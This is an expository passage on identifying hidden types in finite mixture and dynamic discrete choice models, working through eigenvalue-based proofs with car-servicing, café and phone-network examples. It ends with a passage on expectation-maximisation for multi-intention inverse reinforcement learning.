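The first row has the same numbers as the uneven population of raters, so it also fits the even population, whose two types would have a worn car serviced with probabilities 0.745 and 0.255. If these types had a sound car and had it serviced in the first year with probabilities 0.467 and 0.173, they would also match the 0.32 and the 0.196. But their last entry would be 0.1352 instead of 0.1388, so only this entry, which uses all three years, separates the two populations.

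### Reading the types from the eigenvalues

The observer arranges each row of the table in a square matrix:

$$\mathbf P = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.31 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathbf P_k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.32 & 0.196 \\ 0.196 & 0.1388 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The subscript $k$ stands for the starting record, here a sound car and a service. Both matrices are built from the same hidden parts. Let $L$ have one row per type, containing a 1 and the type's probability of servicing a worn car. Let $V$ have the shares on its diagonal and $D_k$ the starting probabilities:

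$$L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 1 & 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad V = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad D_k = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying out confirms that $\mathbf P = L^{\top} V L$ and $\mathbf P_k = L^{\top} V D_k L$. The two products differ only in $D_k$, so multiplying one by the inverse of the other cancels the shares:

$$\mathbf P^{-1}\mathbf P_k = L^{-1} D_k L = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 & -0.144 \\ 0.6 & 0.68 \end{pmatrix}.$$

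An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvalues of a matrix of the form $L^{-1}D_kL$ are the diagonal entries of $D_k$. Here the eigenvalues are the roots of $z^2 - 0.7z + 0.1 = 0$, which are 0.5 and 0.2, the two types' starting probabilities.

The eigenvectors give the policies. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.5 is proportional to $(-0.3,\ 1)$. We can read it as a score that starts every owner at −0.3 and adds one point for servicing a worn car. Casual owners average zero on this score, because they have worn cars serviced 30 per cent of the time, so only careful owners contribute to the population average. Multiplying $\mathbf P$ by this eigenvector gives $(0.2,\ 0.16)$. The 0.2 is the average score, and the 0.16 is the average when owners who don't have a worn car serviced in the other year are counted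 as zero. The ratio $0.16/0.2 = 0.8$ is therefore the careful owners' probability of servicing a worn car. The other eigenvector, $(-0.8,\ 1)$, removes the careful owners in the same way and gives 0.3 for the casual ones. The careful owners' share $w$ follows from the pooled rate, since $0.8w + 0.3(1-w) = 0.5$ gives $w = 0.4$.

The remaining parts of the policies take only linear equations. Suppose that the pooled probability of servicing a sound car is 0.39, and the probability of servicing a sound car in one year and a worn car in the other is 0.237. If $x$ and $y$ are the probabilities that careful and casual owners service a sound car, then

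$$0.4x + 0.6y = 0.39, \qquad 0.4 \times 0.8\,x + 0.6 \times 0.3\,y = 0.237,$$

so $x = 0.6$ and $y = 0.25$. This last step works even for states in which the types behave identically.

With $M$ types the procedure is the same, using matrices with $M$ rows and columns, one for the constant and one for each of $M-1$ different states. The choice probabilities may also change from year to year, for instance because of a recession that affects everybody. Kasahara and Shimotsu show that three observations still suffice if the types differ enough in each year after the first.

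### What fails without each condition

We can plot each type as a point whose coordinates are its probabilities of servicing a sound car and a worn car. Careful owners are at $(0.6, 0.8)$ and casual owners at $(0.25, 0.3)$. With only two years of records, the observer can find the straight line through the two points but not where on the line they lie. Two types further apart on the same line, with suitably adjusted shares and starting probabilities, produce the same two-year records. In their lecture slides *Nonparametric Identification of Finite Mixture Models*, Kasahara and Shimotsu describe the same failure for any pair of observations that are independent given the type, and find a continuum of solutions indexed by two numbers.

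Three years are enough only if the types start differently. If both types began with a sound car and a service with probability 0.32, $\mathbf P_k$ would equal $0.32\,\mathbf P$. Both eigenvalues would then be 0.32 and every vector would be an eigenvector, so the observer could not recover the types from the matrix. The observer can try other starting records, but if none distinguishes the types, a fourth year is needed. Types start alike less often than it may seem, because owners who all buy identical new cars still start differently if they make the first service decision themselves. They start alike if, say, the dealer makes that decision for everybody.

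The number of distinct states also limits how many types this method can separate. With three years of data, the limit is one more than the number of states, because $L$ has a column of ones and one column for each state the observer uses. With two states, sound and worn cars, the limit is three types. If the state is continuous, such as mileage, there may be no limit.

Finally, the types must respond differently enough to a change of state. Two types need only behave differently in at least one state. With three types and two states, the three points must form a triangle. Suppose that three types service sound cars with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and worn cars with probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The types differ, but wear raises each probability by 0.3, so their points lie on one line and $\mathbf P$ has no inverse. A better method of analysing the same data would not help, because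 we can move the three points slightly along their line and adjust the shares and starting probabilities so that every three-year record keeps its frequency.

The assumption that any state can follow any other fails in one of the best-known applications, John Rust's 1987 study of bus engine replacement, which introduced the model in the first section. In Kasahara and Shimotsu's version, a bus's recorded mileage can only stay the same, rise by one or two steps, or return to the start when the operator replaces the engine. Many records are therefore impossible, and the division can't be done for them. Kasahara and Shimotsu instead fix the first and last mileage in a four-period record and use the variation in the two periods between, which is enough to identify three types of bus.

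An observer can check the main conditions without knowing the types, because $\mathbf P$ and $\mathbf P_k$ both come from observable frequencies. It is enough that $\mathbf P$ is invertible and that the eigenvalues of $\mathbf P^{-1}\mathbf P_k$ are distinct. With a finite sample, the estimated matrices contain errors, so two equal eigenvalues will rarely look exactly equal.

The number of types is harder to check. If a matrix like $\mathbf P$ covers more states than necessary, its rank (the number of linearly independent rows) gives a lower bound on the number of types. For the car owners, a version that covers both sound and worn cars has three rows but rank two. The rank can be less than the number of types, because a third type on the line between the other two would leave it unchanged. Applied work usually takes the number as given. *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models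 with Unobserved Heterogeneity* (2026), which still cites the 2009 theorem for identification, assumes that the number is known. In practice, it suggests choosing the number with a statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters or with a sequence of rank tests.

### Why changing circumstances help

Each sequence of states gives an equation in the same unknowns. With $|S|$ states, two actions and $M$ types, the shares, starting probabilities and policies amount to $3M|S|-1$ unknowns. Kasahara and Shimotsu point out that the number of restrictions grows roughly like $|S|^T$ over $T$ periods. For three periods, there are $|S|(|S|+1)(|S|+2)-1$ distinct frequencies.

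| States | Distinct frequencies, three periods | Unknowns, two types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 23 | 11 |
| 10 | 1,319 | 59 |

With one state, there are exactly as many frequencies as unknowns for two types. With ten states, there are more than twenty times as many frequencies as unknowns, and the method can separate up to eleven types.

Comparing the number of frequencies with the number of unknowns can rule identification out but cannot establish it. Two years of records with three states give 23 frequencies for the 17 unknowns of two types, yet the types can still move along their line without changing those frequencies. The count can also make the theorem look too strict. With two states and three years, four types have 23 unknowns, as many as there are frequencies, but the theorem covers only three types. Kasahara and Shimotsu note that their conditions do not use every restriction,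 so a model that fails them may still be identified, at least locally. Local identification means that no nearby set of shares and policies fits equally well.

### Longer panels admit more types

A longer panel lets the observer treat several years as one observation with more possible outcomes. With five years, years two and three form one block and years four and five another. Each block contains the probabilities of servicing a sound car and a worn car, and also the probabilities of servicing two sound cars, two worn cars, or one of each. A type's row in $L$ then has six entries instead of three. The added products also separate the three types that raise their service rate by 0.3, which no longer lie on one line once the squared probabilities are included.

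For an odd number of periods $T$, the largest number of types that the method can separate is

$$\binom{|S|+u}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{T-1}{2}.$$

| States | $T=3$ | $T=5$ | $T=7$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 6 | 21 | 56 |

The first row repeats the rule of $2M-1$ answers for people whose circumstances never change. It also applies to characteristics that vary between people but not over time, so knowing each owner's sex or year of birth doesn't shorten the panel needed, however many categories there are. The figures in the table are upper limits, and the types must still differ enough for the larger matrix to be invertible. Kasahara and Shimotsu argue that this will usually hold if the types respond differently to the state, because the products would be linearly dependent only by coincidence.

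Data on several people can replace data on several periods if the observer knows that the people share a type. Kasahara and Shimotsu give the example of firms competing in local markets, where the hidden type belongs to the market. Two periods are enough if each market has at least three firms and the other conditions hold. The same reasoning would apply to members of a household who share a car and a view of how to look after it.

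Small samples are much less informative than these results suggest. Kasahara and Shimotsu simulated the bus engine model with two equally common types. They compared a maximum-likelihood estimator that used the correct formula with a flexible one that approximated each type's policy by a polynomial inside a logit. With 500 buses and three periods, both estimators had large errors, and the one using the correct formula had larger errors. Kasahara and Shimotsu also started each search from the estimates they would have obtained if the types were visible, which an analyst with real data cannot do.

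### What the theorem leaves for later

The observer now knows that 40 per cent of owners have a worn car serviced with probability 0.8. As with the raters, the softmax rule turns this probability into a difference in value, but here the value is long-run and combines the price of the service, the owner's dislike of breakdowns and the weight the owner puts on next year. A careful owner may hate breakdowns or may simply be more patient. The theorem identifies only policies and shares, so the observer cannot tell which motive explains the behaviour.

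### Leaving the types out

An economist may want to know how costly it is for firms to enter and leave a market, and may regard the firms' other differences as a nuisance. Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo (2019) study this kind of problem in *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models*. In their model, each firm has its own permanent taste $\alpha$ for being in the market, and these tastes may follow any distribution, with any number of types. All firms share a parameter $\beta$, the sum of the entry and exit costs. A firm that was out of the market last year enters this year with log-odds $\alpha$, and one that was in stays with log-odds $\alpha+\beta$.

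Take firms that start outside the market, and compare those that then go out, in, in with those that go in, out, in. Writing 1 for in and 0 for out, the ratio of the probabilities is

$$\frac{P(0,1,1)}{P(1,0,1)} = \frac{\dfrac{1}{1+e^{\alpha}}\cdot\dfrac{e^{\alpha}}{1+e^{\alpha}}\cdot\dfrac{e^{\alpha+\beta}}{1+e^{\alpha+\beta}}}{\dfrac{e^{\alpha}}{1+e^{\alpha}}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1+e^{\alpha+\beta}}\cdot\dfrac{e^{\alpha}}{1+e^{\alpha}}} = e^{\beta}.$$

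The taste $\alpha$ cancels, so the ratio is the same for every firm and equals the ratio of the two histories' frequencies in the whole population. If 12 per cent of firms have the first history and 8 per cent the second, $\beta = \log 1.5 \approx 0.41$, however the tastes are distributed. The two histories have the same starting point, final choice and number of years in the market. Together, these are a sufficient statistic for $\alpha$, because the relative probabilities of histories that share them do not depend on $\alpha$. The model is also testable with three years of data, because firms that start inside the market provide a second estimate of $\beta$, which should agree with the first.

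The argument also holds when firms look ahead, even if their discount factors differ. The future value of being in the market this year doesn't depend on where the firm was last year, so it becomes part of $\alpha$. This is no longer true when payoffs depend on how long ago something happened, such as the time since a machine was last replaced, because the future value then varies with both the elapsed time and the individual taste. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove that their method recovers no payoff parameter in this case unless the effect of elapsed time levels off after some number of periods $d^*$. Even then, it recovers only the last step before the effect levels off. A panel of at least $2d^*+1$ periods is enough to identify $d^*$.

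Ignoring the types leaves their distribution unknown. A $\beta$ of 0.41 multiplies the odds of being in the market by 1.5. This raises the probability of being in from 0.5 to 0.6 for one firm, but only from 0.05 to 0.073 for another. Without knowing how many firms of each kind there are, the economist can't say how much a subsidy for entry would change the number of firms. The method also requires $\beta$ to be the same for everyone. Aguirregabiria and colleagues cite a result by Browning and Carro that when people differ in $\beta$ too, a short panel does not identify the model with an unrestricted distribution of tastes. Browning and Carro returned to assuming a finite number of types.

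A mixture model with the right types should give the same shared parameters as the method without types. Aguirregabiria and colleagues test the mixture by making this comparison, and they apply the test to Rust's bus data.

Sufficient statistics are rare once choices depend on both the previous choice and outside circumstances such as prices. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, replace them with equations that hold on average whatever the individual tastes. Reordering a person's choices across periods leaves the total contribution of their tastes unchanged, so the tastes cancel out of certain ratios of probabilities. The method handles any number of options, needs at least three periods after the initial one, and leaves the distribution of tastes unspecified. They apply it to households' purchases of soft drinks. The method requires that past choices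 do not affect future circumstances. That is reasonable for one household and the price of a soft drink, but it excludes the car owners, whose servicing affects the condition of their cars.

Shin (2026), in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*, allows circumstances to respond to past choices in a way that may differ from person to person. Three periods are still enough to identify the effect of the previous choice. However long the panel, though, conditioning on a sufficient statistic cannot recover the effect of the circumstances. To remove individual tastes and response patterns, the observer must compare histories in which each sequence of circumstance, choice and next circumstance occurs equally often. Such histories also agree on how often each choice coincides with each circumstance, so no variation remains from which to estimate the effect.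 Shin shows that the difficulty extends beyond this method and that identification requires an extra restriction, either on how circumstances respond to choices or on how the records start. Kasahara and Shimotsu's theorem makes a strong restriction of this kind by assuming that every owner's car responds to servicing in the same way.

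## Behaviour that depends on the past: from six observations to four

The method for the car owners assumed that last year's decision did not affect this year's, and that every type's car wore in the same way. People with habits violate the first assumption, and careful owners who also drive more gently violate the second. In either case, how each observation affects the next depends on the type.

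Suppose a café's regular customers order tea or coffee on every visit. Forty per cent are variety seekers, who order coffee with probability 0.8 after tea and 0.3 after coffee. The other 60 per cent are creatures of habit, who order coffee with probability 0.2 after tea and 0.7 after coffee. The café records each customer's orders but not the customer's type.

If customers' last drink affects what they order next, a temporary change has lasting effects. If the café serves everybody coffee today, 54 per cent of customers will order coffee on their next visit, compared with 44 per cent if it serves everybody tea. If customers differed only in fixed tastes, today's drink would make no difference. Leaving out hidden types can badly distort such predictions. In an application to cola purchases, *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity* reports that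 a model without hidden types understates long-run price responses by up to about 85 per cent.

Let $y_t$ be the state and action at time $t$ taken together, which at the café is just the drink. Let $k_m(y,y')$ be the probability that a person of type $m$ moves from $y$ to $y'$ one period later. The probability of a record is then

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,p_m(y_1)\prod_{t=2}^{T}k_m(y_{t-1},y_t).$$

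This formula covers both habits and type-specific transitions, because $k_m$ is the product of the transition probability $f_m(s' \mid s,a)$ and the probability of the next action. An observer who knows $k_m$ can recover $f_m$ by summing $k_m$ over the next action, and then the policy by dividing $k_m$ by $f_m$. Finding $k_m$ is difficult because each $y_t$ in the middle of the record appears in two factors, the step into it and the step out of it. Both steps depend on the type, so the observer can't divide either one out.

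### Fixing every other observation

Kasahara and Shimotsu avoid the problem by looking only at records in which every other observation has the same value. Take the customers who order tea on their first, third and fifth visits. About 24 per cent of customers who come six times do so. Once we know a customer's type and that these three orders were tea, the second, fourth and sixth orders are independent of one another, because each depends only on the teas next to it. Writing $\bar y$ for the fixed value,

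$$P(\bar y,y_2,\bar y,y_4,\bar y,y_6)=\sum_m w_m p_m(\bar y)\,g_m(y_2)\,g_m(y_4)\,k_m(\bar y,y_6),\qquad g_m(y)=k_m(\bar y,y)\,k_m(y,\bar y).$$

The factor $g_m(y)$ is the probability of going from tea to $y$ and back. For coffee, it is $0.8\times0.7=0.56$ for variety seekers and $0.2\times0.3=0.06$ for creatures of habit. The sum now has the same form as the one for the car owners, with three independent pieces of evidence about each person, so the same eigenvalue method recovers its parts.

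With $M$ types, the theorem requires $M-1$ different round trips whose probabilities vary enough between types to make a matrix like $L$ invertible. At least one value must also follow $\bar y$ with a different probability for every type. Six observations can therefore separate at most one more type than there are values of $y$, and longer panels raise that limit.

Fewer observations are enough if some variable that affects decisions changes in the same way for everybody. Suppose cars wear at different rates for different types of owner, but the price of a service, which also affects decisions, does not depend on the type. Kasahara and Shimotsu prove that four observations are then enough, because the observer can hold the other variables fixed and separate the types by their responses to the price.

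### Joining the runs

The records with tea in the odd positions show only what customers do after tea and how they get back to it. To learn what they do after coffee, Kasahara and Shimotsu repeat the procedure with coffee as the fixed value. They then add each type's weights across the runs to get its share, and combine the transitions from each run into a full description of the type.

Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, point out that this last step does not follow. Each run identifies the types only up to relabelling, so type 1 in the tea run may not be type 1 in the coffee run. If the tea run lists variety seekers first and the coffee run creatures of habit, combining the types by number gives the wrong population.

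| | Share | Coffee after tea | Coffee after coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variety seekers | 40% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Creatures of habit | 60% | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Wrongly joined type 1 | 43% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Wrongly joined type 2 | 57% | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The wrongly joined types look like coffee lovers and tea lovers, whose last drink hardly affects what they order next. An observer who accepted these types would predict that serving everybody coffee instead of tea today raises coffee orders on the next visit by 1.5 percentage points, when the true increase is 10. The number of possible mistakes grows quickly with the number of types and values of $y$. With three types and four values, there are 216 ways to join the runs, and only one is right.

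The data rule out the wrong population, the mix of coffee lovers and tea lovers. Customers order tea, coffee and coffee on three successive visits 9.5 per cent of the time, while that mix would do so 12.6 per cent of the time. The argument has a gap because it does not compare records across runs.

This gap also seems easier to close than Higgins and Jochmans suggest. They count only the starting weights and the transitions out of the fixed value as the results of a run, but Kasahara and Shimotsu's 2006 theorem also gives the round-trip probabilities. For the variety seekers, dividing the round-trip probability of 0.56 by 0.8, their probability of moving from tea to coffee, gives 0.7, their probability of returning. The tea run alone therefore describes both types in full. With more than two drinks, the observer can match the tea run to the coffee run using the probabilities of moving between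 tea and coffee, which both runs yield. This works if every type sometimes makes these moves and no two types make them with the same probabilities. Kasahara and Shimotsu's 2006 paper does not include this matching step.

### Assuming an order of types

Hu and Shum (2008), in *Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Models with Unobserved State Variables*, study a more general model in which a person's hidden type may change over time. Their draft uses five observations per person, and the version published in 2012 uses four. Like Kasahara and Shimotsu, they find the types from eigenvalues and eigenvectors, separately for each value of the current observation, so they face the same labelling problem.

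They solve it by assuming that some known summary of what people do next, such as the mean or the median, rises with the type whatever the current observation is. This is reasonable in one of their examples, where a patent's owner decides each year whether to renew it and the hidden variable is the patent's profitability. The owner of a more profitable patent is presumably more likely to renew it in any circumstances, so the observer can number the types in each run from least to most likely to renew.

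At the café the same assumption gives the wrong answer. If one type is more likely than the other to order coffee whatever the previous order was, the 0.8 after tea must belong to the same type as the 0.7 after coffee, and the observer infers the coffee lovers and tea lovers. To get the right answer, the observer would have to assume that the type more likely to order coffee after tea is less likely to do so after coffee. Higgins and Jochmans note that choosing between these assumptions means taking a position on how strongly each type's choices depend on the past. But an observer usually separates the types to find that out.

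According to Higgins and Jochmans, the published version also requires the number of possible observations to equal the number of types. If there are more possible observations than types, the observer could merge some observations, but would then recover the types' behaviour only for the merged categories.

### Four observations without an assumed order

Higgins and Jochmans show that four observations identify the types without any assumption about their order. Their proof uses frequencies that the six-observation argument leaves out, and it relies on three assumptions.

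- **Rank.** For each value $x$, let $P_x$ be the table whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the frequency of the record $j, x, i$. Then $\operatorname{rank} P_x = M$ for every $x$.
- **Return walks.** For every $x$ and any two types $m \neq n$, some walk from $x$ back to $x$ has a different probability for the two types: $k_m(x,x_1)\,k_m(x_1,x_2)\cdots k_m(x_l,x) \neq k_n(x,x_1)\,k_n(x_1,x_2)\cdots k_n(x_l,x)$.
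- **Connection.** There is a value $x_0$ such that, for every other $x$, some walk from $x_0$ to $x$ or from $x$ to $x_0$ has positive probability for every type: $k_m(x_0,x_1)\cdots k_m(x_l,x)>0$ for all $m$, or the same in the other direction.

A walk may go straight to its destination or stop at any number of values on the way.

The first step of the proof is to write the observable frequencies in terms of the types. Let $P_{x,x'}$ be the table of frequencies of the four-visit records $j,x,x',i$. Then

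$$P_x = K_x L_x^{\top}, \qquad P_{x,x'} = K_{x'} D_{x,x'} L_x^{\top}.$$

Each matrix on the right has one column per type. The columns of $K_x$ contain the probabilities of what the type does after $x$, and those of $L_x$ the probabilities of belonging to the type and arriving at $x$ from each starting value. $D_{x,x'}$ has the probabilities $k_m(x,x')$ on its diagonal. When there are as many values as types, as at the café, multiplying by the inverse of $P_x$ removes $L_x$:

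$$C_{x,x'} = P_{x,x'}P_x^{-1} = K_{x'}D_{x,x'}K_x^{-1}.$$

When there are more values than types, $P_x$ has no inverse, so Higgins and Jochmans first compress the tables to $M$ rows and columns. The later steps stay the same.

In the second step, the observer takes each value separately and looks at people who repeat it. The matrix $C_{x,x}$ equals $K_xD_{x,x}K_x^{-1}$, so its eigenvectors are the columns of $K_x$. For tea it is

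$$C_{\text{tea},\text{tea}}=\begin{pmatrix}0.84 & -0.16\\ 0.16 & 0.16\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.2 and 0.8, the two types' probabilities of having tea again. The eigenvectors, scaled to sum to one, are $(0.2, 0.8)$ for variety seekers and $(0.8, 0.2)$ for creatures of habit, which give the probabilities of tea and coffee after tea. Two types may be equally likely to repeat a value, and then their eigenvalues are equal and the eigenvectors ambiguous. The observer can resolve this with a longer walk, since $C_{x_1,x}C_{x,x_1}$ has the same eigenvectors but its eigenvalues are the probabilities of going from $x$ to $x_1$ and back. Longer walks do not require longer records, because the observer multiplies matrices that each come from four observations. The assumption about return walks guarantees that some walk separates each pair of types.

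At this point the observer has the types' behaviour after tea and after coffee in two separate lists, just as in the six-observation argument. The third step matches them. Suppose again that the tea list starts with variety seekers and the coffee list with creatures of habit, and let $\tilde K_{\text{coffee}}$ be $K_{\text{coffee}}$ with its columns in that order. Then

$$\tilde K_{\text{coffee}}^{-1}\;C_{\text{tea},\text{coffee}}\;K_{\text{tea}}=\begin{pmatrix}0 & 0.2\\ 0.8 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

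The columns are in the order of the tea list, and the rows are in the order of the coffee list. The 0.8 in the first column is in the second row, so the first type on the tea list is the second type on the coffee list. If the two lists had the same order, the non-zero entries would be on the diagonal. This step needs a non-zero entry for every type, so all types must be able to make the same walk between the two values. If no type switched directly from tea to coffee, a walk through a third drink could be used instead.

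The last step recovers the remaining unknowns from linear equations. Customers order tea on the first two visits 32.5 per cent of the time, and tea followed by coffee 22.1 per cent of the time. If $u$ and $v$ are the fractions of customers who start with tea and are variety seekers and creatures of habit respectively, then

$$0.2u+0.8v=0.325,\qquad 0.8u+0.2v=0.221,$$

so $u \approx 0.187$ and $v \approx 0.36$. The same calculation for coffee gives 0.213 and 0.24. Adding the two figures for each type gives the shares, 0.4 and 0.6.

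The rank assumption is the most demanding of the three because it must hold for every value. If the two types behaved alike after tea and differed only after coffee, four observations would not be enough for this proof. In the car-owner example, the two types had to behave differently in only one state. The types must also differ in how they arrive at each value, so some combinations of starting probabilities can violate the assumption. Longer records make the assumption less demanding, for the same reason that longer panels allowed for more types of car owner.

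Higgins and Jochmans show that, under similar conditions, $3+p$ observations suffice when choices depend on the last $p$ observations. If café customers' choices depend on their last two drinks, for example, five visits per customer are enough. With $p=0$ the rule gives three, the number needed when the observations are independent given the type.

### A case in which one state does not separate the types

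Higgins and Jochmans illustrate the assumptions with two types and three states. We can think of the states as three mobile phone networks that customers choose between each year.

| Current network | Type 1: chance of 1, 2, 3 next | Type 2: chance of 1, 2, 3 next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |

Type 1 customers never leave network 1 once they join it, and type 2 customers never leave network 2. The types behave differently on every network, and the rank assumption holds if, for example, some type 1 customers start on network 2 and some type 2 customers start on network 1.

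Both types stay on network 3 with probability 0.2, so the direct comparison can't tell them apart there. But going from network 3 to network 1 and back has probability 0 for type 1 and 0.3 for type 2, so this walk separates them. Both types can move from network 3 to either other network in one year, so the observer can use network 3 as $x_0$ to match the lists.

### What differences in transitions add

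The result applies to people who respond to a state once we treat each combination of state and action as one value. The car example has four such values, since a car is either sound or worn and is either serviced or not. If all cars wear in the same way, the two types of owner must have different service rates in at least one state, along with suitable starting probabilities. If wear differs between the types, that difference also helps to separate them. In an extreme case, where a sound car that misses its service is always worn a year later for one type and never for the other, the observer can tell the types apart even if their service rates are alike in some states. Type-specific wear made the three-observation method unusable, but here it makes the rank assumption easier to satisfy.

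### How precise the estimates are

The café's probabilities come from a simulation by Higgins and Jochmans. They generated 10,000 samples of 500 people and estimated the two types by maximum likelihood, starting each search from several initial guesses. The table gives the average estimate, with the standard deviation across samples in brackets.

| | True value | Four observations each | Five observations each |
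|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variety seekers | 0.4 | 0.414 (0.068) | 0.404 (0.046) |
| Variety seekers: coffee after tea | 0.8 | 0.794 (0.058) | 0.800 (0.040) |
| Variety seekers: coffee after coffee | 0.3 | 0.305 (0.048) | 0.301 (0.035) |
| Creatures of habit: coffee after tea | 0.2 | 0.194 (0.035) | 0.199 (0.024) |
| Creatures of habit: coffee after coffee | 0.7 | 0.705 (0.042) | 0.701 (0.029) |

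The estimates are close to the truth on average. A fifth observation per person improves the precision of the estimated share about as much as doubling the number of people would. However, the two types differ sharply in this simulation, and the estimator was given the number of types. The results for the binary raters suggest that types that behave more similarly would require far larger samples.

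### The number of types

With four observations, the proof works for at most $r$ types, where $r$ is the number of values $y$ can take. With $T$ observations, the limit is $r^{(T-2)/2}$ if $T$ is even and $r^{(T-3)/2}$ if $T$ is odd.

| Values of $y$ | $T=4$ | $T=6$ | $T=8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 |

This limit comes from the method, and the data may contain more information. At the café, four visits produce 16 possible records. For every type, the record tea, tea, coffee, tea is as likely as tea, coffee, tea, tea, because both contain the same steps, and the same holds with the drinks exchanged. Since the frequencies must also sum to one, 13 of them are independent, while three types have 11 unknowns. Counting therefore doesn't rule out identifying three types, although the theorem covers only two.

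Under the rank assumption, the number of types equals the rank of $P_x$, so it can also be identified from the data. For example, among customers who have tea on their second visit, 73 per cent of those who had tea on the first visit have tea on the third, compared with 40 per cent of those who had coffee on the first. If all customers belonged to one type and only the last drink mattered, the two figures would be equal and $P_{\text{tea}}$ would have rank one. The first order helps to predict the third only because it is evidence about the customer's type.

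Without the rank assumption, the rank is only a lower bound on the number of types, as it was for the car owners. A table with two rows cannot have a rank above two, so three types of café customer would also produce a rank of two. The tables for the phone networks have three rows but a rank of two, which is stronger evidence, though not proof, that there are two types.

Sampling error nearly always gives an estimated table full rank, so applied researchers need a statistical criterion to choose the number of types. Ahn and Kasahara (2026), in *Event-Study Designs for Discrete Outcomes with Latent Transition Heterogeneity*, use the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. They prove that its probability of selecting the true number of types approaches one as the sample grows.

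One of their applications studies the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990. They compare the monthly transitions of disabled and non-disabled working-age adults between employment, unemployment and being out of the labour force. For each hidden type, they use the transitions of the non-disabled adults to predict what disabled adults would have done without the law. The criterion selects two types, and the estimates show short-term falls in employment, mainly because more people went straight from employment to being out of the labour force. The predictions need each type's transitions from all three statuses, so they would be wrong if one type's transitions from one status were joined to another type's transitions from a different status.

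### Three observations

In *On Mixtures of Markov Chains* (2016), Gupta, Kumar and Vassilvitskii showed that three observations can sometimes be enough. According to Higgins and Jochmans, this approach needs the rank assumption and at least twice as many values as types, and it isn't guaranteed to work even then. It can't separate the two types of café customer, but it might if the café sold four drinks.

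With three observations, the observer has the tables $P_x$ but not $P_{x,x'}$, so no two tables differ only in the diagonal matrix that supplied the eigenvalues. The observer can still use the fact that the same probability $k_m(j,x)$ describes the first step of some records and the second step of others. Higgins and Jochmans think that fewer than four observations are unlikely to identify the types in general without extra restrictions of this kind.

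### Recent work that relies on six observations

Higgins and Jochmans list several papers that cite Kasahara and Shimotsu's theorem as proof that the types in their models are identified, and researchers still use it. Bruneel-Zupanc (2025), in *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models*, extends the six-observation argument to people who decide in each period whether to work and how much to spend. One reason not to switch to the four-observation proof is that it requires each type's transition probabilities to stay the same over time, whereas Bruneel-Zupanc lets people's choice probabilities change between periods.

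Each run orders the types arbitrarily, so the paper matches types across runs by their shares, assuming that no two types have the same share. But a type's weight in a run is its share multiplied by its probability of starting at the fixed value. Bruneel-Zupanc's formula for the whole record includes this probability, while the formulas for the weights omit it.

At the café, the types have shares of 40 and 60 per cent, but their weights are in the ratio 34 to 66 in the tea run and 47 to 53 in the coffee run, so no weight in one run equals a weight in the other. Pairing the larger weights gives the right match here, but it would fail if 65 per cent of variety seekers started with coffee instead of 53 per cent. Matching by shares is valid if all types have the same starting probabilities, which is unlikely when people made choices before the records began. The round-trip probabilities provide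 a way to match the runs without relying on the starting probabilities.

*Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, which Kasahara and Shimotsu co-wrote in 2026, cites both their theorem and Hu and Shum's for identification. Its types share the same transition probabilities, but its simulations include firms that enter and leave a market, where last period's choice is normally part of the state. The labelling gap matters less for the estimates because the paper specifies a formula for each type's reward. A single set of reward parameters then determines what a type does in every state, so there are no separate lists to join. But the types' identification may depend on the formula being right.

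## Sorting unlabelled trajectories by type

The identification proofs assume an unlimited number of people, but real sets of demonstrations often contain a few hundred or a few thousand trajectories, each dozens of steps long. Most possible trajectories never occur in such data, but a single long trajectory can be enough to identify the type that produced it. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning therefore usually try to group the trajectories and fit a reward to each group, which they call multi-intention inverse reinforcement learning.

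### Fitting by expectation maximisation

Most of this work builds on the 2011 algorithm of Babeş-Vroman and colleagues, which uses expectation maximisation, a general procedure for fitting models when some of the data are missing. Here the missing data are the types. The algorithm starts from a random guess at each type's share and reward, and then alternates between two steps. In the expectation step, it works out the policy $\pi_m$ that each guessed reward implies, and from that the probability that trajectory $i$ belongs to type $m$:

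$$z_{im} = \frac{w_m \prod_t \pi_m(a_t \mid s_t)}{\sum_{n} w_{n} \prod_t \pi_{n}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The maximisation step sets each type's share to the average of the probabilities $z_{im}$ over trajectories and refits that type's reward by ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, weighting trajectory $i$ by $z_{im}$.

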